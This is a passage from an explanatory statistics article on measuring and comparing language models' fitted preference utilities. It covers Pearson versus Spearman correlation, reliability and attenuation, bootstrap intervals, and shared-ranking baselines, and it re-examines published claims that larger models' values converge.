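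If Pearson is higher than Spearman, the agreement depends mainly on items at the extremes, as with the asteroid. If Spearman is higher, some items at the extremes probably deviate from the general pattern. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury et al., 2025) discusses this for a different comparison, between language models' and people's ratings of words.

In the second case, suppose two models have identical utilities for 99 outcomes, with a standard deviation of 1, but one puts the hundredth outcome at +5 and the other puts it at −5. The Pearson correlation is about 0.60 and rho is 0.94. Both values are correct because the models agree about almost everything and disagree strongly about one outcome. That disagreement may be the most interesting fact in the dataset, but it could also be an error, such as a description that one model misread.

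An analyst who finds a large difference between the two correlations should plot one vector against the other and label the outcomes farthest from the center. The analyst should then check whether those outcomes won or lost all their comparisons, and recompute both correlations without them. A curved band of points with no outliers suggests that the two fits used different noise curves or that one vector contains strengths instead of utilities.

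The choice often makes little difference. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) scored several methods of predicting language models' behavior by the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured rates. Rescoring with Spearman changed no method's average by more than 0.05 and left their order the same.

The choice mattered more in *Mind the Gap*, where Mahajan and colleagues asked whether more capable models have stated values closer to their revealed ones. In the version with neutral answers to the abstract questions only, the Spearman correlation between capability and closeness was 0.58 (p = 0.02), and the Pearson correlation was 0.42 (p = 0.11). Only the Spearman correlation was significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. With only 16 models, the evidence is weak either way.

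### Testing the fit before trusting its distances

Pearson correlation is reliable only if the distances between fitted utilities are, so it makes sense to test those distances first. Predicting the winners of pairs left out of the fit doesn't test them, because any increasing transformation of a utility vector predicts the same winners. Zhou and Ackerman's high accuracy on such pairs therefore supports the order of their utilities but not the spacing.

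The same is true of another of their checks. Saving more members of the same religion, nationality or animal species should have a higher utility, so they computed Spearman's rho between the number saved and the fitted utility. Spearman is suitable here because utility isn't expected to rise linearly with the number saved. The average rho was 0.9998.

A test of the distances has to use probabilities. The simplest test groups the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compares each group's prediction with the observed choices. If the fit predicts 0.73 for a group of pairs, the predicted favorites should be chosen about 73 percent of the time. This comparison can distinguish M1 from its doubled version, although both predict the same winner in every pair.

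Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test that covers both Bradley-Terry and the equal-σ Thurstonian model. It splits the answers for each pair into two halves and fits the utilities to the first half. Suppose the second half has k answers, Z of which favor x over y, and the fit predicts a probability F. The pair's contribution to the test statistic is

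Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) − 2F·Z/k + F²

On average this equals the squared difference between F and the true choice probability. If the model chose x in 9 of 10 answers and the fit predicted 0.73, the contribution is 0.800 − 1.314 + 0.533, or about 0.019. Squaring 0.9 − 0.73 directly would give 0.029, but that method overestimates on average because it includes the sampling noise in the 9 out of 10. To decide whether the total is too large, Makur and Singh simulate many datasets in which the formula is true and use the 95th percentile of their totals as the threshold.

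They applied the test to a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from pairs of chatbots. About 10 percent of random splits exceeded the threshold when the data included only a few chatbots, rising to about 60 percent with 21. They concluded that groups of about nine were small enough for an accurate fit. These numbers come from human choices and may not apply to language models' preferences. But the formula has more chances to fail on a longer list, and preference studies often use hundreds of outcomes. As with Swait and Louviere's test, this test will also detect misfits too small to matter when the dataset is large, so the size of the discrepancy is more useful than a rejection alone.

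If the order looks sound but the probabilities are wrong, one remedy is to estimate the noise curve along with the utilities. Yamasaki alternates between fitting the utilities with the curve held fixed and fitting the curve with the utilities held fixed, requiring only that a larger utility gap never lowers the chance of winning. In experiments with simulated data and with football, baseball and tennis results, this could improve both predictions and rankings. The fitted curve can have flat stretches, so two competitors with different utilities may each get exactly a 50% chance of beating the other when there is too little data to separate them. Yamasaki therefore ranks each competitor by the sum of its predicted probabilities of beating each of the others.

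Counting cycles tests whether the choices fit a single ranking. Three outcomes have three pairs and eight possible combinations of winners, two of which form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles in 25 percent of triples. Even choices that follow a Bradley-Terry model produce some cycles by chance when there are few answers per pair. The baseline should therefore be data simulated from the fitted utilities, using the same pairs and the same number of answers. More cycles than in the simulation suggest that no single ranking describes the choices well, in which case rho and tau are poor summaries too.

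### Rankings of 200 films

Jee and Shaw (2026) carried out several of these checks in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral which of two films they preferred. The 200 films included 80 that critics admired but had little commercial success, 80 commercial hits without critical recognition, and 40 that had both critical recognition and commercial success. Each model made 20,000 choices in five separate runs, and Jee and Shaw used a Bradley-Terry fit to estimate each film's utility in each run.

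Cycles made up between 3.8 and 12.7 percent of triples, compared with 16.1 to 19.9 percent in data simulated from the fitted utilities. Jee and Shaw conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is a conservative approximation, because the choices were more coherent than it predicts. This supports the fitted rankings more than the distances between utilities, because they sampled at a temperature of 0, and a model that saw the same question ten times gave its majority answer at least 96 percent of the time on average. If the fitted probability for a film is 0.73, the model would probably choose the same film nearly every time, rather than choosing that one in 73 of 100 repetitions. Rank correlation is therefore the safer measure for such data.

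Jee and Shaw used Spearman's rho to compare rankings from different runs of the same model. Average rho ranged from 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Haiku had the lowest value even though it never changed its answer when they repeated a question. Each run covered at most a fifth of the 19,900 possible film pairs, so the variation probably came from which pairs a run included and the order of the two films in each pair.

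For the four larger models, they also varied the wording. Asking which film the model preferred, which it liked more, or which was closer to its taste produced similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. Asking which film it would recommend to a general audience produced a ranking that correlated with the others at only 0.26 to 0.31.

The main result was that all eight models favored critically acclaimed films over commercial hits. The acclaimed films won between 66 and 88 percent of direct comparisons, and in every family the larger model favored them more. These win rates do not depend on the fitted distances, but they do depend on which pairs the researchers chose. The procedure selected films with similar utilities more often, which probably pulled the rates toward 50 percent. After Jee and Shaw standardized the utilities, the difference between the two groups of films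 was also larger in the bigger models, so longer vectors do not alone explain the larger difference.

Imperfect agreement between runs also lowers the correlation between models. Two models with identical tastes in film, each measured in a single run, would have a rho of about 0.83 to 0.93 instead of 1. Correcting for this requires an estimate of each ranking's reliability.

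## Checking the effect of noise and of the outcomes chosen

Errors in the fitted utilities can make the correlation between two vectors too low. The correlation can also be high just because the list is full of outcomes that every model ranks alike. Centering, standardizing and switching to ranks solve neither problem.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Call a model's true utilities the ones that an unlimited number of answers to the same questions would give. With a limited number of answers, the fit gives u + e for one model and v + f for another, where u and v are the true utilities and e and f are errors. Suppose the errors are unrelated to the utilities and to each other. On average they leave the covariance of the two vectors unchanged, but they increase both variances, so

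observed r = cov(u, v) / √[(var u + var e)(var v + var f)]

The reliability of the first vector is var u / (var u + var e), the share of its variance that is not error. Substituting this and the matching expression for the second vector gives

observed r = true r × √(reliability of u × reliability of v)

Charles Spearman published this attenuation formula in 1904. *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation* (Moss, 2022) states it with the same assumption of independent errors.

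Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utility vectors is 0.9, whatever the models' size. If small models have reliabilities of 0.6, their observed correlation is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If large models have reliabilities of 0.95, theirs is 0.86. A graph of correlation against size would appear to show strong convergence, although only the noise differed.

Reliability depends on how far apart the true utilities are as well as on the size of the errors. With twenty answers per pair, M1 = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) has a reliability of about 0.96. M3, whose utilities are one fifth of M1's, has a reliability of about 0.70, even though its errors are smaller. Their true correlation is 1, but the formula predicts an observed correlation of about 0.82. Raising M3's reliability to 0.95 would take about 160 answers per pair. If larger models choose more consistently, their vectors will be more reliable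 for the same number of questions.

Test data have two reliabilities, one for people's scores and one for item difficulties. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* advises using the item reliability when correlating two sets of item measures. Outcomes correspond to items here, so the relevant variance is across outcomes within one model's vector.

### Estimating reliability from split halves

To estimate reliability, split the model's answers to each pair at random into two halves, with both orders of the options equally represented in each half. Then fit a vector to each half and correlate the two vectors. Call this correlation h. Each half-fit has about twice the error variance of the full fit, so h is lower than the full fit's reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

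reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

For M3, h would be about 0.54, which gives 0.70. The value of h from any single split depends partly on chance, so it is best to average h over many random splits.

With k equal parts instead of two, the formula becomes kh / (1 + (k − 1)h), where h is the average correlation between parts. In Jee and Shaw's film rankings, the average rho between separate runs was 0.83 to 0.93, and the final utilities averaged five runs. The formula therefore gives those utilities a reliability of roughly 0.96 to 0.99. Two models with identical tastes would correlate at 0.96 or more on the averaged utilities, so noise is a minor problem for comparisons that use them.

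Comparing separate runs is also a stricter check than splitting one run in half. Jee and Shaw's procedure gave more comparisons to films that did well early on, so a chance result near the start could affect the rest of the run. Both halves of that run would share the effect, but an independent run would not.

At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so splitting the repeated answers into halves is uninformative. The two halves would agree almost perfectly even if the researchers had asked about too few pairs of outcomes to determine the utilities. At this temperature, the halves should contain different pairs.

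### When the correction misleads

Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of u × reliability of v) estimates the true correlation. The estimate can exceed 1, as when an observed correlation of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 give 1.08. A value slightly above 1 usually means that chance made the observed correlation too high or the estimated reliabilities too low. The division also magnifies sampling error. If both reliabilities are 0.3, an error of 0.1 in the observed correlation becomes an error of 0.33.

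The correction makes the comparison less accurate if the two models' errors are related. Suppose researchers ask about each pair in only one order, and both models tend to pick whichever outcome is listed as option A. This bias raises the utilities of the same outcomes in both vectors, which inflates the observed correlation. Comparing split halves won't reveal the problem because both halves contain the same bias, and correcting for random noise will inflate the correlation further.

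An outcome that always loses causes a different error. It gets a very low utility in both halves, and one extreme outcome can dominate a Pearson correlation, so h may be 0.99 even when the order of the remaining outcomes is mostly noise. It is worth recomputing h without such outcomes.

Johnson (1950) objected to split-half reliabilities on more general grounds. Two forms of a test never measure exactly the same thing, and Johnson argued that this mismatch lowers the correlation between the forms but not the correlation between two different tests. A split-half reliability includes the mismatch as error, so the correction overshoots, especially when the forms are less alike.

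The objection is strongest when the halves use different prompts. For example, Jee and Shaw's preference and recommendation prompts gave rankings that correlated at only about 0.3. If someone used 0.3 as the reliability of both models' preferences, and the two models correlated at 0.6 on the preference question, the corrected correlation would be 2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The low correlation between wordings reflects a real difference between the questions, not noise in the answers.

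Comparing halves that use a single prompt cannot show how much the prompt matters. It would not have revealed the jump in correlation that Mahajan and colleagues saw when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions. A reliability estimated from one prompt therefore supports claims only about that prompt, and broader claims need vectors fitted under several prompts.

### Resampling the answers and refitting

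A bootstrap estimates how much a correlation would vary if someone repeated the study. For each pair of outcomes with twenty answers, a program draws twenty at random with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits both models' utilities and recomputes the correlation. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the correlations form an interval.

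Refitting matters because errors in the utilities are correlated. An unusual run of answers about a and b changes the estimates for both, and in turn for every outcome compared with either. Adding independent random errors to the fitted vectors would not reproduce these correlations.

However, the bootstrap interval can be too low. The original data already contain noise, and resampling adds about as much again. If the true correlation is 0.9 and both vectors have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.54. The resampled vectors have reliabilities of only about 0.43, so the bootstrap correlations average about 0.39, and a narrow interval around that value might not include 0.54. One remedy is to use the bootstrap only for the interval's width and correct the bias with the attenuation formula.

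The bootstrap is also weak for unanimous pairs. When a model picks the same outcome all twenty times, every resample gives twenty wins, so the bootstrap treats the preference as certain. Simulating new answers from the fitted probabilities avoids this, but it relies on the choice formula being right.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, used a refitting bootstrap to compare models with people. They had records of adults in Chile, France and Brazil who had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. They gave open-weight models each person's age, sex and political position, and asked the models to make the same twenty choices as that person. They then fitted one Bradley-Terry vector to the pooled human choices in each country and another to each model's pooled choices. Three models had these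 rank correlations with the human ranking:

| Country | People | Proposals | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 1,991 | 90 | 0.37 to 0.69 |
| France | 843 | 120 | 0.52 to 0.82 |
| Brazil | 434 | 67 | 0.13 to 0.67 |

For their intervals, they drew a random sample of people 2,000 times, kept all twenty choices of each person drawn, and refitted the human and model vectors each time. Keeping each person's choices together is right because those choices are not independent. For a language model, one would similarly resample whole runs or prompt wordings if the answers within each one share an influence. Each repetition also used the same people for both vectors, which preserves the pairing.

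Their fits used a ridge penalty, and they repeated them with penalty settings ten times smaller and ten times larger. They report that the overall pattern held in a second analysis, which measured how differently left- and right-wing people valued each proposal. This check is useful for any study with a penalty, particularly where some outcomes appear in few comparisons. In the second analysis, the right-wing groups in France and Brazil had only 137 and 89 people, so each proposal appeared in only about 50 of a group's choices.

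Several intervals in the second analysis are off-center in the way one would expect from extra noise. For one model in France, the correlation between the human and simulated left–right differences was 0.49, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.53. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia warn that when a statistic is discrete or skewed, the full-sample estimate may not lie in the middle of such an interval, or even inside it. The second addition of noise is probably part of the reason here.

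An influence that is the same in every resample, such as the prompt's wording, can change the result by much more than the width of the interval. For Chile, Qwen3-32B had a correlation of −0.44 in this analysis, with an interval from −0.48 to −0.38. The prompt gave each person's political position as a bare number out of ten. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 meant extreme right, the correlation became +0.41.

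The rank correlations for France and Brazil have a similar weakness. The public records list the proposal that the person chose as option A, and the fits in the table used that order. A model that leaned toward A would therefore agree with the human ranking because of the order of the options. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia averaged over both orders, and over prompts with and without the person's political position, the highest correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.74 in France and from 0.67 to 0.55 in Brazil. In Brazil, the correlation for a model that leaned toward B rose from 0.13 to 0.31. The change in prompts may account for some of these differences, but a position bias would produce changes in the same directions.

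### Resampling the outcomes

Resampling answers keeps the list of outcomes fixed. We have to resample the outcomes too to find out whether the correlation would hold for another list of the same kind. A program draws n outcomes at random from the list of n, again allowing repeats, and recomputes the correlation using both models' utilities for each outcome drawn.

The two intervals can be very different. With a million answers per pair, resampling answers would put the correlation between M1 and M2 very close to 0. Resampling their five outcomes would give a 95 percent interval from −1 to 1, because nearly a tenth of the draws contain only two different outcomes, and any two outcomes give a correlation of 1 or −1. This uncertainty is smaller with longer lists of outcomes. If two models correlate at 0.5 and their utilities are roughly normal, the standard error from the choice of outcomes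 is about 0.11 with 50 outcomes and 0.03 with 500.

Fuentes-Jofre and Candia computed both kinds of interval for some of their results. When they swapped the order of the options, the model Gemma 4-12B chose the same proposal 77.9 percent of the time. The interval was 77.4 to 78.4 percent when they resampled only people, and more than six times as wide, 74.1 to 80.6 percent, when they resampled proposals as well. They also found that telling the model a person's political position lowered its agreement with that person's choices by about 2.6 percentage points in the swapped order. The wider interval for that effect is 0.1 to 5.7 points, which barely excludes zero.

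Resampling outcomes assumes that the list resembles a random sample from some larger set. Researchers usually write their lists by hand, so the interval is a rough guide at best. The interval is also too narrow when outcomes come in families, as on Zhou and Ackerman's lists, where many outcomes differ only in the number of lives saved. Resampling whole families, such as all the outcomes about one religion, is more realistic than resampling single outcomes.

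### Rankings that all models share

Suppose each model's utilities are the sum of a ranking that all models share and a part of its own. If the shared ranking accounts for a share s of the variance in both vectors, and is unrelated to either model's own part, then

r = s + (1 − s) × (correlation between the models' own parts)

With s = 0.8, two models correlate at 0.8 even if their own parts are unrelated. If their own parts are exactly opposite, they still correlate at 0.6. We can see this by using 2 × M1 as the shared ranking, and adding M2 for one model and subtracting it for the other:

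(4, 2, 0, −2, −4) + (1, −2, 0, 2, −1) = (5, 0, 0, 0, −5)

(4, 2, 0, −2, −4) − (1, −2, 0, 2, −1) = (3, 4, 0, −4, −3)

The dot product is 30 and both squared lengths are 50, so r is 0.6. On this list, r falls between 0.6 and 1 no matter how the preferences particular to one model relate to those particular to the other.

The choice of outcomes can easily make models' rankings agree by accident. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, saving more lives within a group almost always had a higher utility. If the number of lives affected utility twice as much as religion did, in standard deviations, it would account for 80 percent of the variance. The models would then correlate at about 0.8 even if their preferences among religions were uncorrelated.

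Personality psychologists have the same difficulty when they compare two people's ratings on a list of traits. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, calls it the normativeness problem and separates the similarity of two profiles from how closely each one follows the average profile. Borkenau and Leising (2016), in *A More Complete Picture of Personality*, explain the distinction with an imaginary man named Tim:

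| | Lazy | Self-assured | Friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tim's ratings (raw profile) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Average person (normative profile) | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Difference (distinctive profile) | +2 | +1 | −1 |

Tim's raw profile correlates at 0.92 with the average person's because both score higher on friendliness than on laziness, even though Tim is lazier and less friendly than most people. Any two people's raw profiles will tend to look alike for the same reason.

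For language models, normative similarity is how closely a model follows the average ranking, and distinctive similarity is whether two models depart from that ranking in the same ways. If larger models correlate more highly with each other, either kind of similarity may have increased. Borkenau and Leising observe that favorable descriptions of people resemble each other more than unfavorable ones do, perhaps because there are fewer ways to be ideal than to fall short. If developers all train their models toward widely approved answers, normative similarity could increase in the same way, without the models sharing any unusual preference.

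The simulated people in Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study may be an extreme case. In the main comparisons, their positions on a two-dimensional map of preferences varied only 0.4 to 10.5 percent as much as real people's. But in eight of nine comparisons, the utilities fitted to a model's pooled choices were more spread out than the human utilities. Both results would follow if a model gave nearly everyone it imitated the same ranking, since pooled choices are more one-sided when the choosers agree.

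### Subtracting each outcome's average

The usual remedy is to subtract the average profile. For utility vectors, this means standardizing each model's vector so that decisive models don't dominate the average, subtracting each outcome's average utility across models, and correlating what is left. If the set contains ten models from one company and one from each of five others, averaging within companies first also helps.

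Psychologists normalize profiles in different ways. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracts averages computed separately for men and women before correlating partners' profiles. Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015), in *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, also divided each trait by its standard deviation across people. They used 4,115 people's self-ratings and an acquaintance's ratings of each person. Dividing weights every trait equally, which is reasonable for traits on which people differ widely. It is riskier with language models. If all models give an outcome nearly the same utility, most of the remaining variation is noise, and dividing would magnify it.

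Subtracting averages has a side effect. The residuals for each outcome (the utilities after subtraction) must sum to zero across models, so if one model is above the average, others have to be below it. Let k models have residual vectors of equal length L. The sum of the vectors is zero, and so is its squared length:

0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average correlation)

The average correlation between residuals is therefore −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three models, −0.14 for eight and −0.05 for 23. For two models it is −1, so the method is useless with a single pair. Models that have nothing in common beyond the shared ranking will have slightly negative residual correlations, so the baseline for them is −1/(k − 1), not zero.

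The average residual correlation is −1/(k − 1) whether the models are unrelated or nearly identical, so it cannot measure whether a whole group has converged. If a researcher subtracted separate averages for eight small models and eight large ones, the residual correlations in both groups would average −0.14 regardless of the data. Residual correlations can show only that some pairs are closer than others. Subtracting one average across all sixteen models would at least allow a comparison between the groups.

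Another option is to compute the average from models outside the pair. This reverses the bias, because the reference group's errors and peculiarities now enter both residuals. If the group has q models, residuals that would otherwise be uncorrelated correlate at about +1/(q + 1), which is small for a large group.

Residuals are also much less reliable than the original utilities, because the subtraction removes shared variance but leaves the noise. If the shared ranking makes up 80 percent of the true variance, the reliability of the residuals is about 0.79 for a vector with an original reliability of 0.95, and only about 0.23 for one with an original reliability of 0.6. Any correction for attenuation therefore needs split-half estimates made after the subtraction.

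*Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* takes a different approach. It leaves the profiles as they are and includes their positivity as a separate predictor alongside their distance. The closest equivalent for language models is a partial correlation, which removes what two models share with a consensus ranking C computed from other models:

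(r_uv − r_uC × r_vC) / √[(1 − r_uC²)(1 − r_vC²)]

Suppose two models each correlate at 0.894 with the consensus. If the consensus were all they shared, we would expect them to correlate with each other at 0.894 × 0.894, or about 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.8 gives a partial correlation of 0, and an observed correlation of 0.9 gives 0.5. Unlike simple subtraction, partial correlation allows for one model following the consensus more closely than another.

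If the question is how often two models would make the same choice, the raw correlation is a better measure than the correlation with the consensus removed, because shared preferences count as much as any others.

### Correlations within and across domains

A list that mixes subject areas can create a shared ranking of the areas. Take a list with two domains of equal size, and suppose each model's utilities average 2 in one domain and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The difference between domains then makes up 80 percent of the variance. The correlation over the whole list depends on whether the two models rank the domains alike:

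| Correlation within each domain | Whole list, same domain on top | Whole list, opposite domains on top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −1 |

Two models' correlation across all outcomes can be −0.6 even if they agree perfectly within every domain, or +0.6 even if they disagree completely within every domain. It is therefore better to report the correlation within each domain and, separately, whether the models rank the domains alike. The second comparison is weak evidence when there are few domains, because each domain contributes only one point to the correlation.

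Noise lowers correlations more within a domain than over the whole list. If the error variance in this example is 0.25, the reliability is 0.95 over the whole list and 0.8 within a domain. A true within-domain correlation of 0.9 would then be measured as 0.72, so part of any drop from the whole list to a single domain is due to noise.

The choice of domains can affect the results even when no single domain dominates. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia refitted their preference maps after leaving out each of the three policy topics with the most data, one at a time. The main contrasts mostly held, but the correlation between human and model distances among proposals varied with which topics remained.

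Similar averages can also hide disagreement within a model's answers. If each model mixes several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues propose, two models may share one ordering but have opposite versions of another. A single correlation between their utility vectors will combine this agreement and disagreement, and adding more outcomes will not separate them.

### Harder baselines than random vectors

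Researchers often compare an observed correlation with the correlation between random vectors, and Mazeika and colleagues also generated random utilities for comparison. For 500 outcomes, two random vectors have a correlation between −0.09 and 0.09 about 95 percent of the time. Nearly any two working models will have a higher correlation than that, because both will prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact. A higher correlation than random vectors therefore shows only that the models have something in common.

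Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's results show how much the baseline can change a conclusion. They tested whether a model, given a description of a person in Chile, could predict the last two of that person's twenty choices. The models were right between 53.0 and 61.4 percent of the time, above the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a rule that used no information about the person, only each proposal's popularity in the earlier choices, was right 67.9 percent of the time.

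For utility vectors, a comparable baseline predicts each model's utilities from a few obvious features, such as whether anyone dies and how many people benefit. If two models' utilities correlate no more highly than the predictions for them do, there is little evidence that the models share anything subtler. Jee and Shaw took a similar approach to explaining their film utilities, with regressions that used the number of IMDb votes to measure fame and IMDb user ratings to measure popular appeal. Before adjusting for fame, the models tended to favor films with both critical and commercial success over films with critical success alone. Adjusting for fame reversed this, and adding the user ratings removed much of the disadvantage of purely commercial films. Two models could therefore rank films similarly largely because both favor famous and well-rated films.

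Human rankings make another useful baseline. If two models correlate at 0.7 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with a ranking made by a large group of people, their similarity may come mostly from opinions that are common in their training text.

To run a restricted shuffle, which requires no list of features, the researcher sorts the outcomes into categories such as gifts, policies and catastrophes, shuffles each model's utilities within each category, and recomputes the correlation. This keeps the models' shared ranking of categories but removes their agreement about outcomes within each category. Repeating the shuffle many times gives the range of correlations that the categories alone would produce. The researcher should choose the categories before seeing the results, because finer categories raise the baseline correlation.

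The baseline is most informative when compared with a ceiling, which is the correlation that two models with identical true utilities would show at their noise levels. The ceiling equals √(reliability of u × reliability of v). As an example, we can use the small and large models from the start of this section, all with a true correlation of 0.9, and assume that a shared ranking of categories makes up 80 percent of their true variance.

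| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from shuffling within categories | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Observed correlation | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Ceiling | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Position between baseline and ceiling | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The observed correlations for the large and small models are both halfway between their baseline and their ceiling, which gives each a score of 0.5. This is also the true correlation between the parts of the models' preferences that the categories do not explain. The observed correlations alone suggest that the large models are much more alike than the small ones. For the small models, the baseline and the ceiling are only 0.12 apart, so an error of 0.03 in the observed correlation would change their score to 0.25 or 0.75.

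## Rereading published claims that models' values converge

The main evidence that language models' values converge comes from *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities and called this "utility convergence". They suspect that overlapping training data causes it.

### The two plots behind the claim

Each model's utility vector has 500 entries, fitted to 20 answers on each of 8,965 pairs of outcomes.

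The first plot is a matrix of cosine similarities between 21 models, ordered by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Similarity is higher among the models with higher scores. The paper often calls this order "scale", but it doesn't quite match model size, since Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters comes above Llama 2 with 13 billion.

The second plot shows how much models with similar MMLU scores differ. For each model, Mazeika and colleagues took the four other models with the closest scores, computed the standard deviation of each outcome's utility across the five, and averaged over outcomes. This spread falls as MMLU rises, with a correlation of −97.6 percent.

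The matrix has eight models from Meta, seven from Alibaba, three from Google and three from OpenAI, none newer than 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 are on the paper's list of models but not in the matrix. Shared developers do not explain the trend, even though models from one developer may be alike for reasons unrelated to capability. Pairs from the same developer are equally common at both ends of the capability range, making up 4 of the 15 pairs among the six lowest-scoring models and 4 of the 15 among the six highest-scoring.

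### Whether "cosine" means Pearson here

Mazeika and colleagues do not state where the zero of each vector lies, and a cosine depends on the zero unless the vectors are centered. Several details suggest that they are. The entries of the convergence matrix are called cosine similarities in the description of the method and correlations in the description of the results. The robustness checks use matrices of Pearson correlations, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as similar to the convergence matrix. The five example utilities in one of their diagrams fall on both sides of zero, from −0.76 to 0.92.

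The public reimplementation of the method standardizes every vector, which suggests that the original code does too. If so, the cosines in the matrix equal Pearson correlations. The paper links to its code and data, so anyone can check this.

Even without deliberate centering, the error would probably be small. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves the predictions unchanged, so moving the mean does not improve the fit. If a program starts every utility near zero and improves the fit step by step, the mean will usually stay near zero. If the mean were 0.3 standard deviations above zero in both vectors, a correlation of 0.5 would appear as a cosine of 0.54. The large errors in earlier examples came from means several standard deviations away from zero, and nothing in the paper suggests offsets of that size.

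### Two plots, largely one finding

If the vectors are standardized, the spread plot mostly repeats the matrix. Take k models. For one outcome, the variance of its utility across the models equals the sum of the squared differences between all pairs of models, divided by k(k − 1). Averaged over outcomes, the squared difference between two standardized vectors is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of models, so

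average variance within an outcome = 1 − average correlation between models

For example, among the first three models introduced earlier, M1 and M3 correlate at 1, and each correlates at 0 with M2, so the average pairwise correlation is 1/3. After standardizing, the variances of outcomes a to e across the three models are 0.17, 1.5, 0, 1.5 and 0.17, which average 2/3.

Mazeika and colleagues averaged standard deviations instead of variances. The square of an average standard deviation is never larger than the average variance, so for standardized vectors, a spread of s means an average correlation of at most 1 − s². The vertical axis of their plot runs from 0.1 to 0.7. If the vectors are standardized, the average correlation is at most 0.99 at the bottom of that range and at most 0.51 at the top.

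The falling spread therefore does not independently confirm the rising similarity. The −97.6 percent correlation also looks stronger than it is, because neighboring points share most of their models. The 21 models can form only four non-overlapping groups of five. Averaging over overlapping groups smooths out the scatter around a trend. If 21 evenly spaced models each had a value that correlated with MMLU at −0.90, averages over groups of five would correlate with it at about −0.97.

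If the vectors are not standardized, the spread also depends on their lengths. Larger models choose more consistently, so if utilities are measured in units of the choice noise, their vectors would be longer and the spread would tend to rise. A fall in the spread despite this would be stronger evidence of convergence. But this model fits a separate variance for each outcome, so the unit of utility may not be tied to the noise, and we would have to check the code to know which case applies.

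### How much could noise explain?

Random errors lower correlations, so similarity could rise with MMLU only because larger models' utilities are more reliable. Two of the paper's other results make this plausible. As MMLU rises, the utilities predict held-out choices more accurately (a correlation of 75.6 percent), and models choose their favored outcome more consistently (a correlation of 87.3 percent).

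A model without preferences would score above 50 percent on the second measure. Mazeika and colleagues simulated one that answered "A" or "B" at random, and it appeared to choose its favored outcome 58.7 percent of the time. We should expect this from twenty coin flips, which rarely split exactly ten to ten. The utilities fitted to these random answers predicted 50.3 percent of held-out choices, while those fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0 percent.

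The paper reports no split-half reliabilities, but its prediction accuracies allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a model's preference on each pair differs from what its utilities predict by a random amount, independent of the other pairs, and that the utilities are roughly normal. Each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, so most of this noise averages out when the utilities are fitted. The table shows what this implies for two models with equal accuracy whose utilities have a true correlation of 0.9.

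| Held-out choices predicted correctly | Estimated reliability | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 92% | above 0.99 | 0.90 |

The paper's accuracy axis starts at 65 percent, so noise of this kind could raise the correlation from about 0.77 among the weakest models to 0.90 among the strongest. That would be a visible trend. But if the vectors are standardized and the least similar groups are near the top of the spread axis, those groups have an average correlation of only about 0.5 or lower. Noise probably explains only part of the rise.

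Split-half reliabilities would give a better estimate. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities correlated highly across changes of language, spelling, question wording and option labels. But they ran these tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are among the six highest-scoring models in the matrix, so the results don't show how reliable the smaller models' utilities are.

Split halves would also miss errors that recur in both halves. A small model may not understand what a national carbon tax is and may consistently rank it by some feature of the wording. Its vector could then be highly reliable but have little to do with the situations described. Larger models might agree more because they understand the descriptions better. Mazeika and colleagues compare utility convergence to the way models' representations of facts become more alike with scale. To separate better understanding from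 more similar values, researchers could test which outcomes each model understands, then compare models only on the outcomes that all of them understand.

### Obvious rankings and mixed subjects

The 500 outcomes range from gifts to catastrophes, so nearly all models will share an obvious ranking of them. If stronger models follow this ranking more closely, similarity will rise with MMLU score even if the models agree on nothing else.

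The paper's random baseline can't rule this out. It appears in the robustness matrices, which compare different prompts for one model, and it shows only that arbitrary vectors don't correlate highly.

The simulated politicians are more informative. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician, repeated the forced choices, and correlated the resulting vectors. The correlation was highest between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, at 0.98, and lowest between Sanders and Donald Trump, at 0.13. The method can therefore produce nearly unrelated vectors, so high correlations are not an automatic result of the fit.

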